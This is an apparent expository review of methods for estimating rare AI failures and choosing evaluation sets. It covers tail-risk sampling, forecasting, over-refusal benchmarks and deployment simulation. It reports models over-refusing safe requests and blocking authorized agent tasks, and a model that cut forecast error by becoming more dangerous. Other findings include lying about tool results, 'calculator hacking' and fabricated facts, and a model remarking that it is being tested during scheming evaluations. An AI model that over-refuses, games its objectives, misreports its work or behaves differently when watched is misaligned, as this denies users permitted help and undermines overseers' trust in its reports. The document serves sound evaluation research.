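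The best method depends on whether underestimates are worse than overestimates. When both counted equally on a logarithmic scale, splitting had a lower error than recombining parts for all three models. Recombining parts tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, so it did better on measures that penalize underestimates heavily. A developer who fears missing a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer it. Importance sampling often found no failing prompt for the rarest targets and returned an estimate of zero.

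The references are also uncertain at that extreme, because a token with a probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative error of 48%. The splitting method can also reach internal states that no real text would produce. Parulekar and Liu treat their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certification, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on larger models or on answers longer than one token.

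### The same request 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. They took 313 plainly worded harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, and sent each one 10,000 times to five safety-trained open models. A judge model scored every answer.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try with the likeliest token at each step | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random tries |
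|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on one try, but Llama gave at least one harmful answer to more of the requests after 10,000.

With so many answers, even a very accurate judge could produce some of these results by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of requests with no harmful answers would appear to have at least one. Olmo-3-7B's figure of only 17.9% suggests that the error rate is lower. If the judge were equally likely to make a mistake on every request, an error rate above about 1 in 50,000 would have pushed Olmo past that figure through false alarms alone. At 1 in 50,000, false alarms would account for at most 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points, unless Llama's answers are harder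 to judge.

### Sampling from a more failure-prone copy

Sending every request 10,000 times takes a lot of computing, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. Their proposal distribution is a copy of the model, altered to give harmful answers more often. As with a drive in simulated traffic, the weight of an answer is a product, here with one factor for each token:

w = [p(token 1)/q(token 1)] × [p(token 2)/q(token 2)] × …

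where p is a token's probability under the original model and q its probability under the copy, given the prompt and the tokens so far.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in 10,000 times, and the copy does so once in five. Of 500 answers from the copy, about 100 are harmful. Their weights average 0.0005, so adding them up and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original would most likely have contained no harmful ones.

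The weight of a 200-token answer is a product of 200 factors, so the weights can become as uneven as they do for long drives. To limit this, the copy generates only the first part of the answer and the original model finishes it, so every later factor is exactly 1.

The researchers can also blend the two models' probabilities at each token. If half of the blend comes from the original model, each token multiplies the weight by at most 2, so the limit over ten tokens is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Hesterberg's defensive mixture sets a lower limit because it chooses one distribution for the whole test. With the same half share, the entire weight cannot exceed 2.

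Altering the copy more strongly produces more harmful answers, but those answers resemble the original's less, and the weights become more uneven. To choose the strength, the switching point and the blend, Angell and colleagues try random settings on a tenth of the requests. They then use the cross-entropy method to pick the setting that best matches the weighted harmful answers from those trials, and apply it to all the requests.

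The resulting estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for two other faults, flattering the user and inventing facts. Its advantage over ordinary sampling was larger where the fault was rarer.

The comparison provides less evidence about the rarest failures. It leaves out requests for which none of 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful, and these make up 82% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. If exactly one of the 10,000 was harmful, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The paper also reports some far smaller estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request, that are too small to check with any feasible number of ordinary answers. If the original model gives a kind of harmful answer that the copy seldom writes, the estimate will be too low with no sign of the error, as in the low-sun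 example.

A precise estimate for one wording of a request is also little help in predicting the risk from another. The researchers had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was 1.3 in 10 million, but for the riskiest paraphrase it was 28%. The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful answers after fewer tries.

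### Reallocating effort among partial answers

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses Weighted Ensemble, a method related to multilevel splitting. It draws every token from the original model rather than an altered copy, and selects which partial answers to continue.

Suppose the model starts 1,000 answers to a prompt, each with a weight of 1/1,000. After 20 tokens, 990 look like refusals and 10 seem to be complying. The method puts them in two groups and continues 500 answers from each, copying or dropping answers as needed. Each group keeps its total weight, so the 500 refusals share 0.99 and the 500 compliant answers share 0.01, or 0.00002 each. If 50 of the compliant ones turn out harmful, the estimate is 50 × 0.00002, or 1 in 1,000. One thousand ordinary answers would have produced about one harmful answer instead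 of 50. (The 50 are worth less than 50 independent failures, because they all descend from ten beginnings.)

The estimate is unbiased no matter how the method groups answers, but poor grouping makes it much less precise. A judge has little text to score early in an answer, so the best versions group answers by the model's internal states at first and by the judge's score later.

The table shows results for a tiny story-writing model and one prompt, with 14,336 samples per run. All figures are toxic stories per 100,000. The last row is calculated from the reference rate, which comes from about a million ordinary samples.

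| Method | Average estimate over 40 runs | Standard deviation of a single run |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, internal states then judge | 1.29 | 2.00 |
| Weighted Ensemble, judge only | 1.86 | 4.79 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 |
| Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.72 |
| Random testing | 1.24 | 2.94 |

The best version needs about half as many samples as random testing for the same precision. The method of Angell and colleagues did worse than random testing here, despite its large savings on the StrongREJECT requests, so the gains evidently depend on the model, the prompt and the tuning. Even with the best version, the standard deviation of a single run's estimate is larger than the rate being estimated. The reference value is based on only about 13 toxic stories, so we cannot tell from the table which average is closest to the truth.

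Liu and colleagues also tested their method on Llama-3.1-8B with harmful requests, and its estimates were closer to the reference than those of the other methods. But these failures were fairly common. For the three categories they report, a tester would expect about 3, 27 and 39 harmful answers in 1,024 ordinary samples.

Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the test. In one experiment, the researchers lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. Weighted Ensemble gave estimates between 28.5 and 33.0 from the old samples. The method of Angell and colleagues gave 12.1 because its proposal targeted the old definition and rarely produced the stories that now counted as toxic. Developers often revise their rules and replace their judges, and reusing old samples would save them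 from repeating the whole test.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend the model with a less safe variant in varying proportions, measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and extrapolate to the original model. If a blend with 70% of the original complies 4% of the time and one with 80% complies 0.4% of the time, extending a straight line on a logarithmic scale gives an estimate of 0.004% for the original alone, or 1 in 25,000.

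On Qwen 3 4B, this method matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers and beat importance sampling. The task was to distinguish requests the model sometimes obeys from those it refused 100,000 times in a row, which requires ranking the requests well but not estimating each probability accurately. Unlike importance sampling, the method is not guaranteed to be right on average, and the straight line is an observed pattern that might not hold elsewhere.

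### From a thousand prompts to a hundred thousand

A developer who can measure f(x) for each test prompt still has to say something about prompts that nobody has sent yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in the test. They first convert each per-prompt probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log f)

which rises as f rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for the highest scores

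log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Under the formula, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of f by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the line passes through f = 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest 1 in 100 and f = 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest 1 in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4, and the forecast assumes that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase.

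| Number of prompts | Exponent | Forecast of f for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

The forecast is sensitive to the few prompts at the top. If the second point had been 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 18% instead of 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each of 19 substances. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared the forecasts with what happened on larger sets. The table gives the average error, in orders of magnitude, for this method and for a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

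| What they forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest f among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with f above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure, one answer per prompt | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest f, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, rising to 86% for those that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the highest f 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

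The chance of at least one failure can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to cause one. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

In most of these tests, f was the probability of one particular harmful sentence. This takes a single pass through the model to compute, but it misses every other way of saying the same thing. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled complete answers and looked for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Angell and colleagues offer their importance-sampling estimates as a better input for such forecasts. They used 30% of their paraphrases to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. This was probably easier than predicting the risk of new requests, because a random split puts versions of the same request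 in both groups.

Jones and colleagues experimented with sets of prompts up to about a thousand times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion extends the line by six orders of magnitude instead of three. The method also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test, but attackers change their prompts when an attempt fails.

### Why the forecast can be too low

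*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates the error of these forecasts into parts. The first comes from which prompts the test happens to include, and it usually makes the forecast too high. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts as a 1-in-1,000 prompt, but its average rarity on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 1,780. The tenth riskiest is about 1 in 105, close to the 1 in 100 that the method assumes. The fitted line therefore shows risk rising too quickly as prompts get rarer, and extending it makes the error larger.

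A second part depends on whether the true curve bends away from the line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third part appears when real use includes a rare and dangerous kind of prompt that the test lacks, which makes the forecast too low. In one experiment, 0.32% of prompts are of this kind. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none, while 891 prompts in use have a 94% chance of containing at least one.

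An earlier version of *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* described over-prediction as the typical error and the safer one. The newer version adds evidence from real conversations that weakens this reassurance. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic and forecast the highest chance, across a larger set of such prompts, that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the larger set had only eight times as many prompts as the test.

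### Training a model to fail predictably

If a model's behaviour on common prompts reveals nothing about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting formula can make up for it. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model itself so that the existing formula works. At each step, they split a large collection of prompts at random into a small test set and a large "deployment" set. They forecast the highest scores in the large set from the small one, and adjust the model to reduce

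Σ wⱼ (forecastⱼ − actualⱼ)²

where j runs over the highest scores in the large set and wⱼ sets how much each one counts.

A model can reduce this error by becoming more dangerous, for example by failing more on ordinary prompts until it fails on them as often as on the rare ones. This happened in a game where the model had to keep a password secret. Without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore applies only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk.

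With this safeguard, the squared error in the password game fell by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training. Both kinds of training reduced the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. At that level the forecast's accuracy hardly matters, because the model will practically never leak the password in the way the score measures.

A gentler version, which changes the model as little as possible, is a better test of whether the idea is useful. The first attempts to use the main method on the toxic prompts left the model unable to answer. The gentler version reduced the squared error on those prompts by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error fell by a factor of about 1.8. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

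Training against a score can also make the score less trustworthy. In the password game, the score covered only the first token of the answer, so a model could have learned to leak the password later. The researchers checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer answers from each version of a larger model. The untrained version leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained version in none. If the answers were independent, the 3/p rule puts the trained version's leak rate below about 1 in 2,700 for that mix of prompts.

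The training prompts already included the rare, dangerous kind that the small test sets usually missed, and the researchers tested the model only on new examples of the same kinds. They have not shown that the training improves forecasts for kinds of failure that nobody has collected yet.

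## Should an AI evaluation set hold borderline cases, hard cases or ordinary traffic?

The forecasting methods above take a set of prompts as given, but the choice of prompts determines which claims the results can support. Borderline cases differ only slightly from cases where the right answer is the opposite, so they show whether a model changes its behaviour in the right place. Hard cases, which testers pick because models tend to fail on them, can refute a claim that a failure never happens. Ordinary traffic shows how often failures happen in use.

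Some safety claims need evidence other than prompt tests. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) sorted documented safety claims by whether prompts could test them. Prompts could test 20 of the 31 claims for Claude Opus 4.8 and 9 of the 25 for GPT-5.5. The researchers took their prompts from an existing set, which did not cover two of the testable claims about refusal. They reported those two as "not covered" instead of counting them as claims without a known counterexample.

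### Contrast sets and paired prompts

People who write test questions fall into habits, and a model can score well by learning those habits. In one reading-comprehension dataset, 2 was the most common answer to questions beginning "How many". Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed having experts make small edits to test items so that the right answer changes. For example, changing "We ate spaghetti with forks" to "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" makes the "with" phrase describe the spaghetti instead of the eating. The edited versions form a contrast set around the original item.

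A model is consistent on a contrast set if it gets every version right, including the original. Consistency is a much stricter measure than accuracy. If every safe request is paired with an unsafe one, a model that refuses everything gets half of the requests right but never both in a pair, so its consistency is zero.

Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a leading model of the time on each. Four of the results, as scores out of 100, were:

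| Task | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The last model had scored 95.7 on a standard test of sentence structure. Each test sentence had two plausible readings, so a consistency of 17.3 means the model hardly ever changed its reading when the final words changed. The edits did not make the film reviews noticeably harder for people, who scored 94.3 on the originals and 93.9 on the edited versions.

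An expert needed one to three minutes for most edits, or about a working week for 1,000. The method has only what Gardner and colleagues call "negative predictive power". An error shows that the model's decision boundary is wrong near that item, but a perfect score does not show that the boundary is right, because nobody can write out every similar input.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to refusals, using 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe counterparts, such as how to kill a person. Llama 2, with its original instructions from Meta, fully refused 99.5% of the unsafe questions, but it also fully refused 38% of the safe ones and partly refused another 21.6%. An unmoderated Mistral model fully refused 0.8% of the safe questions and only 23.5% of the unsafe ones. Llama 2 would look excellent if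 tested only on the unsafe questions, as would Mistral if tested only on the safe ones.

Current models refuse very few of the questions in the safe half. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models on them in August 2026, and each model refused between one and seven of the 250 questions (0.4% to 2.8%). These counts are too low to rank most of the models, but the set can still detect when a new version has become much more cautious.

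### Sets that search for the edge

Developers of newer sets look for harmless prompts that models still refuse. *EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an evolutionary search to find them. A language model rewrites a starting prompt in several ways, for example by adding violent words, a suspicious context or extreme emotion. In a separate call, the model discards any version that has become harmful. The program scores the rest by how likely a refusal is and how confident it would be, combines parts of the best ones and repeats the process. It occasionally accepts a worse prompt to keep the search from getting stuck.

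The resulting 582 prompts produced 85% more refusals across nine models than the next-best set, but the advantage did not last. The table gives Jordan's refusal rates for August 2026, with one answer per prompt. All the sets except StrongREJECT contain prompts that their makers consider harmless.

| Set | Prompts | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
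| XSTest, safe half | 250 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| EVOREFUSE | 582 | 2.2% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 11.9% | 11.2% | 2.7% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2% | 9.9% | 19.3% | 32.8% | 25.9% | 7.0% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.7% | 26.3% | 27.1% | 45.2% | 36.7% | 15.2% |
| StrongREJECT, harmful | 313 | 80.8% | 82.1% | 97.4% | 97.8% | 97.4% | 94.9% |

All six models refused EVOREFUSE prompts less often than prompts from the older OR-Bench-Hard set. Wu and colleagues had targeted Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, in their search, and a prompt that is borderline for that model may be far from borderline for a newer one. A developer who wants borderline cases therefore has to search again for each new model.

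The figures for Opus 5 also don't count prompts blocked by a separate filter that the provider runs. On OR-Bench-Hard, the filter blocked 17.4% of prompts and Opus 5 refused another 6.2%. On StrongREJECT, the filter blocked 16.3% and Opus 5 refused another 80.8%, for a total of 97.1%. Blocked prompts should count alongside refusals in a claim about the deployed system, but not in a claim about the model alone.

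Matched prompts make it easier to tell good judgement from general caution. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 groups of three protein-design requests. Within a group, the task stays the same while the target changes from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous microbe or a listed toxin. Across 19 models, refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. The researchers compared judgement using Youden's J, the refusal rate on requests a model should refuse minus the rate on those it should answer. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate.

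*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 groups of four tasks for agents, which are models that act through software tools. The tasks in each group share the same tools and workflow. One is plainly harmless, one is plainly harmful, one looks risky but the agent has permission to do it, and one looks routine but would require an action the agent has no permission to take.

| Model | Risky-looking authorized tasks completed | Routine-looking unauthorized actions blocked |
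|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 would score the same on a test of unauthorized actions alone, although Kimi K3 completes twice as many of the authorized tasks. Models probably fail authorized tasks mostly because of caution rather than lack of skill, since the uncensored version of a fairly small model completes 90% of them.

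### What "near the boundary" means for text

Prompts, unlike speeds, have no natural scale of distance. Gardner and colleagues define a contrast set as a sample of inputs within a given distance of the original, but they leave the distance to expert judgement. "Kill a Python process" and "kill a person" have similar wording but very different meanings. XSTest's safe prompts resemble dangerous requests only in vocabulary, because they were deliberately chosen to be clearly safe.

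Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, measure position inside the model instead. They record the model's internal state h for each prompt, reduced to a few dimensions. They then compute a direction v, which runs from the average state for harmful prompts to the average state for harmless prompts that several models refuse. A candidate prompt x, rewritten from a harmful seed prompt s, gets the score

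score(x) = cosine of the angle between h(x) − h(s) and v

MORBench contains 8,400 prompts, the 100 highest-scoring in each of 12 categories for each of seven languages. The score measures only the direction in which rewriting moved a prompt, so a short move and one that goes far past the boundary get the same score if they are in the same direction. A high score therefore suggests that a refusal is likely, but doesn't show how far the prompt is from the boundary.

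Testers can also find borderline cases by asking the same question several times. If a model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses, the prompt is by definition borderline for that model. Jordan put refused harmless prompts to each model four more times. Among prompts with enough clear results, Opus 5 gave mixed results on 10.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 15.0% and GPT-5.6 sol on 1.9%. These shares depend heavily on the rule for handling disagreements between the two judge models about whether a reply is a refusal. Under different reasonable rules, the share for GPT-5.6 sol ranged from 1.1% to 29.1%, because the judges disagreed most about borderline replies.

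Asking a model whether it will refuse a request is least reliable for borderline requests, where testers most need the answer. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) compared four models' predictions of their own refusals with their actual responses. GPT-5.2's sensitivity, a measure that is zero for guessing, fell from 1.78 on clearly safe requests to 0.51 on probably safe ones. For a predictor with no bias towards either answer, that is a fall from about 81% correct to about 60%.

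These methods all find where the model's behaviour changes. A safety test also needs cases near the point where the right answer under the rule changes, and people are less reliable on those cases too. On one of the contrast sets, researchers who had not written the edits scored 88.4 on the edited items and 95.2 on the originals. If careful readers get a tenth of the borderline items wrong, or disagree about them, the set cannot support a claim that a model errs on fewer than 2%.

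Weidener and colleagues avoid disagreement over risk labels by taking them from official lists of dangerous organisms and toxins, but these labels describe the target rather than the request. A protein that binds tightly to a toxin might be a treatment for poisoning, so a model that helps to design one is not necessarily making a mistake. People who checked Yang and colleagues' groups found the intended contrast between authorized and unauthorized tasks in 98.0% of them. If the same were true of the 1,000 groups in the test, about 20 would lack that contrast, four times the number of unauthorized actions that GPT-5.5 failed to block. A tester can limit this problem by having several people label each item and reporting the results with and without the disputed items.

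### What hard cases can show

One confirmed failure refutes a region claim, and hard cases are a quick way to find one. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* started with 97 harmful requests from an existing set. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94 of them and GPT-5.5 refused 93. The researchers then rewrote refused requests, trying to keep the harmful intent, and found 126 apparent cases in which Opus 4.8 helped with the new version and 186 in which GPT-5.5 did. They checked a sample of 150 rewritten requests by hand, because helping with a request that has lost its harmful intent is not a failure.

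A model's failure rate on hard cases is not the same as its failure rate in use. Importance weights cannot correct the figure because nobody knows how common these prompts are in use, which is also true of tests that an auditor chooses freely.

OpenAI tests its models on "challenging prompts", real user prompts that previously led to bad answers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report GPT-5.4's results on these prompts alongside the rates they measured in ChatGPT after release. Their figures show how far apart the two rates can be.

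| Disallowed content | Unsafe answers to challenging prompts | Unsafe answers per 100,000 in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers about violence two and a half times as often as unsafe answers about sexual content on the challenging prompts, but only an eighth as often in ordinary use. The rate on challenging prompts is about 60 times the rate in ordinary use for sexual content and more than 1,200 times for violence, so no single factor converts one rate into the other. GPT-5.4 also gave no unsafe answers to the challenging prompts about extremism or non-violent wrongdoing, although it gave some in ordinary use.

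Old failures can also make a new model look safer than it is. Suppose models A and B each fail on 1% of prompts, but on unrelated ones. If a tester collects 1,000 of A's failures and gives them to B, B will fail on about 10, so it seems a hundred times as safe as A. A set made from B's failures would likewise favour A. For this reason, Gardner and colleagues keep models out of the process when experts write contrast sets.

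Hard cases are still the best material for checking that a known fault is gone and for finding failures to train on. They can also be the only practical evidence about harms that ordinary traffic hardly ever triggers.

### Simulating a deployment with ordinary traffic

OpenAI now replays past conversations using a model it has not yet released, a method it announced in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. The researchers randomly sample user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, remove everything after each one, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and looks for new ones. The share of replies showing each kind is the forecast rate for the released model. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

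Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with user identities removed. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are unsafe content, such as hate or encouraging self-harm, and the other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample leaves out business customers, API users, conversations with attached files and users who do not let OpenAI use their data.

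The simplest forecast is whether a problem will become more or less common. For unsafe content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Part of the gap comes from the three cases on extremism. No model had given an unsafe answer to the challenging prompts on that subject, so they predicted no change and were counted as wrong each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

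The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The table shows five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
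| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly how much lying about tools would increase, even though the rate tripled. But the researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat an assumption of no change from the previous model, and the results did not support it. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but did slightly worse on average (p = 0.66) on the preregistered score, which penalizes a forecast for giving the observed count a low probability. The ground it lost on fabricated facts alone was greater than the whole difference in score.

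Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favors the simulation because it includes only cases where the assumption is wrong by at least that factor. A developer cannot know before release which cases those will be.

For six of nine kinds of unsafe content, the simulation did better than estimates the researchers calculated from the challenging prompts (p = 0.047). They do not treat this result as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the analysis after seeing the outcomes. They had also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, though before they looked at the real rates.

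The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but 35.2 occurred, about 21 times as many. It also got the direction of change wrong. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real systems, such as how tools respond, rather than to changes in what users ask. They estimate that a perfect copy of the real system would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

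Agents are harder to test because they may make hundreds of calls to tools that have changed since the original conversation. In a separate test on about 120,000 of its own employees' coding sessions, OpenAI had a language model imitate the tools' responses. A second model tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the imitating model could consult the original session, the code and records of past tool calls. A perfect imitation would give 50%. This shows that the simulated sessions look realistic, but not that the forecasts for agents are accurate.

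The forecasts and the rates measured after release come from the same graders. If a grader overlooks half of all fabricated facts before release, it will probably do so afterward too. The forecast can then match the measured rate while both are half the true rate.

Outside researchers cannot sample ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 WildChat conversations for each model, the average forecast error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude). That is accurate enough to distinguish a common problem from a very rare one, but not to support a claim that a rate is below a particular limit.

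### The detection floor

A sample of ordinary conversations also limits how rare a new problem can be before an audit is likely to miss it. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations after release. They assumed that the audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds, with a 5% chance in total of missing one, which leaves 0.5% for each. The floor is then the rate θ at which

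P(fewer than 10 cases in 700,000) = 0.5%

The lowest problem rate the test can reliably detect is 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000. A problem at that rate would appear 20 times on average, so it would be unlikely to appear fewer than ten times. The 3/p rule gives a much lower rate, about 1 in 233,000, but it applies only to a single kind of failure that the tester would recognize the first time it appeared. With 200,000 conversations, roughly the number sampled from each earlier release, the 1 in 35,000 limit rises to 1 in 10,000.

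The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. But in a service that sends a billion replies a day, a new problem just below the audit's detection floor could affect more than 28,000 replies daily. There is also little evidence for the assumption that the audit will detect every problem with ten cases. The only new problem in the period studied was calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers found afterwards that an audit of simulated conversations would have caught it.

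### Models that recognize a test

Another weakness of hand-written test sets is that models can often tell they are tests. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The model often relied on obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

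A model that can recognize a test when asked may not behave differently during one, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks that it was being tested. These appeared in 26.8% of transcripts from tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer's aims), but in only 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. A grader also judged that the remarks influenced the model's decisions far more in the scheming tests. In ordinary mathematics and programming tests, the model could identify the test when asked but never mentioned it in its reasoning. A low failure rate on a scheming test may therefore partly reflect the model's behavior when it recognizes that it is being tested.

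A model is more likely to identify borderline and hard cases as tests than replayed traffic, because strange wording and neatly paired prompts are signs of a test. A tester can place one of these cases inside a real conversation, then check whether the model still identifies it as a test.

### Benchmarks that shrink around the average

Running a full benchmark on every new version takes a lot of computing, so researchers have found ways to estimate the average score from far fewer questions. The tinyBenchmarks method groups questions that past models tended to get right or wrong together, then keeps one question from each group and weights it by the group's size. Adaptive testing chooses each next question based on the answers so far. It favours questions that the model has about an even chance of getting right, because the information a question gives about the model's ability is proportional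 to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a right answer.

Both methods can work well for ranking models by average ability and still remove the items that a safety claim depends on. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items:

| Items | Number | Results for past models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions of varying difficulty | 800 | Some passed, some failed |
| Easy arithmetic | 180 | All passed |
| Requests for dangerous instructions | 20 | All passed, by refusing |

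The arithmetic questions and the dangerous requests have identical records, so grouping puts all 200 together. If the method keeps one at random, there is a 90% chance that it keeps an arithmetic question. A new model that helps with all 20 dangerous requests would then lose no marks for doing so. In the other 10% of cases, the short version would deduct 20 percentage points. The average deduction is 2 points, which matches the drop on the full benchmark, but the score from any single short version is misleading.

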